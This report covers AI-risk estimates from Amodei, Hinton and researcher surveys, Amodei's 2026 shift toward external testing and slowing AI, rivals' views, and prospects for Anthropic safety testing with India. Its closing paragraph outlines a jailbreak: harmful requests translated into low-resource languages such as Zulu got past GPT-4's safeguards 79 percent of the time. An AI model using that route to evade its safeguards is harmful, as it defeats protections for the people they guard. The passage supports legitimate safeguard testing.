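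These are rough guesses rather than calculations. In 2025 Amodei gave a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well" and a 25 percent chance that they go "really badly", which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future. "Really badly" could also include a lasting dictatorship, so the 25 percent isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of control within 100 years was 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent.

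### From transparency to slowing down

Amodei's proposals became much stronger during 2026. In January he wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents, but he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought only a "slight moderation" was possible. If democracies denied China advanced chips, he argued, they could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully.

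By June, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described Mythos Preview as proof that AI had become a national security matter, and wrote that biological risks might soon follow and serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model's release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe airplane.

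That month Anthropic also said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared AI to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

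His competitors took similar positions. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". But none of them has explained how to overcome the obstacle Amodei described in January, which is that a country or company that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't.

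### The offer to test models with India

As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor the Indian government appears to have announced a joint safety test, although Amodei proposed such work in his keynote. India's AI safety institute, set up in 2025 as a network of universities and other organizations, was an obvious partner. But the summit's voluntary commitments covered only data on AI use and tests in different languages, and Anthropic's work with Karya measures Claude's usefulness in Indian languages rather than its dangers.

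Anthropic has given deeper access to testers elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says that in October the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

India could help test AI safeguards in languages that British and American testers can't easily cover. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time. Today's models are much better in small languages and probably harder to fool. Indian testers are in a good position to find out whether these models' safeguards work as well in Bodo or Santali as in English.
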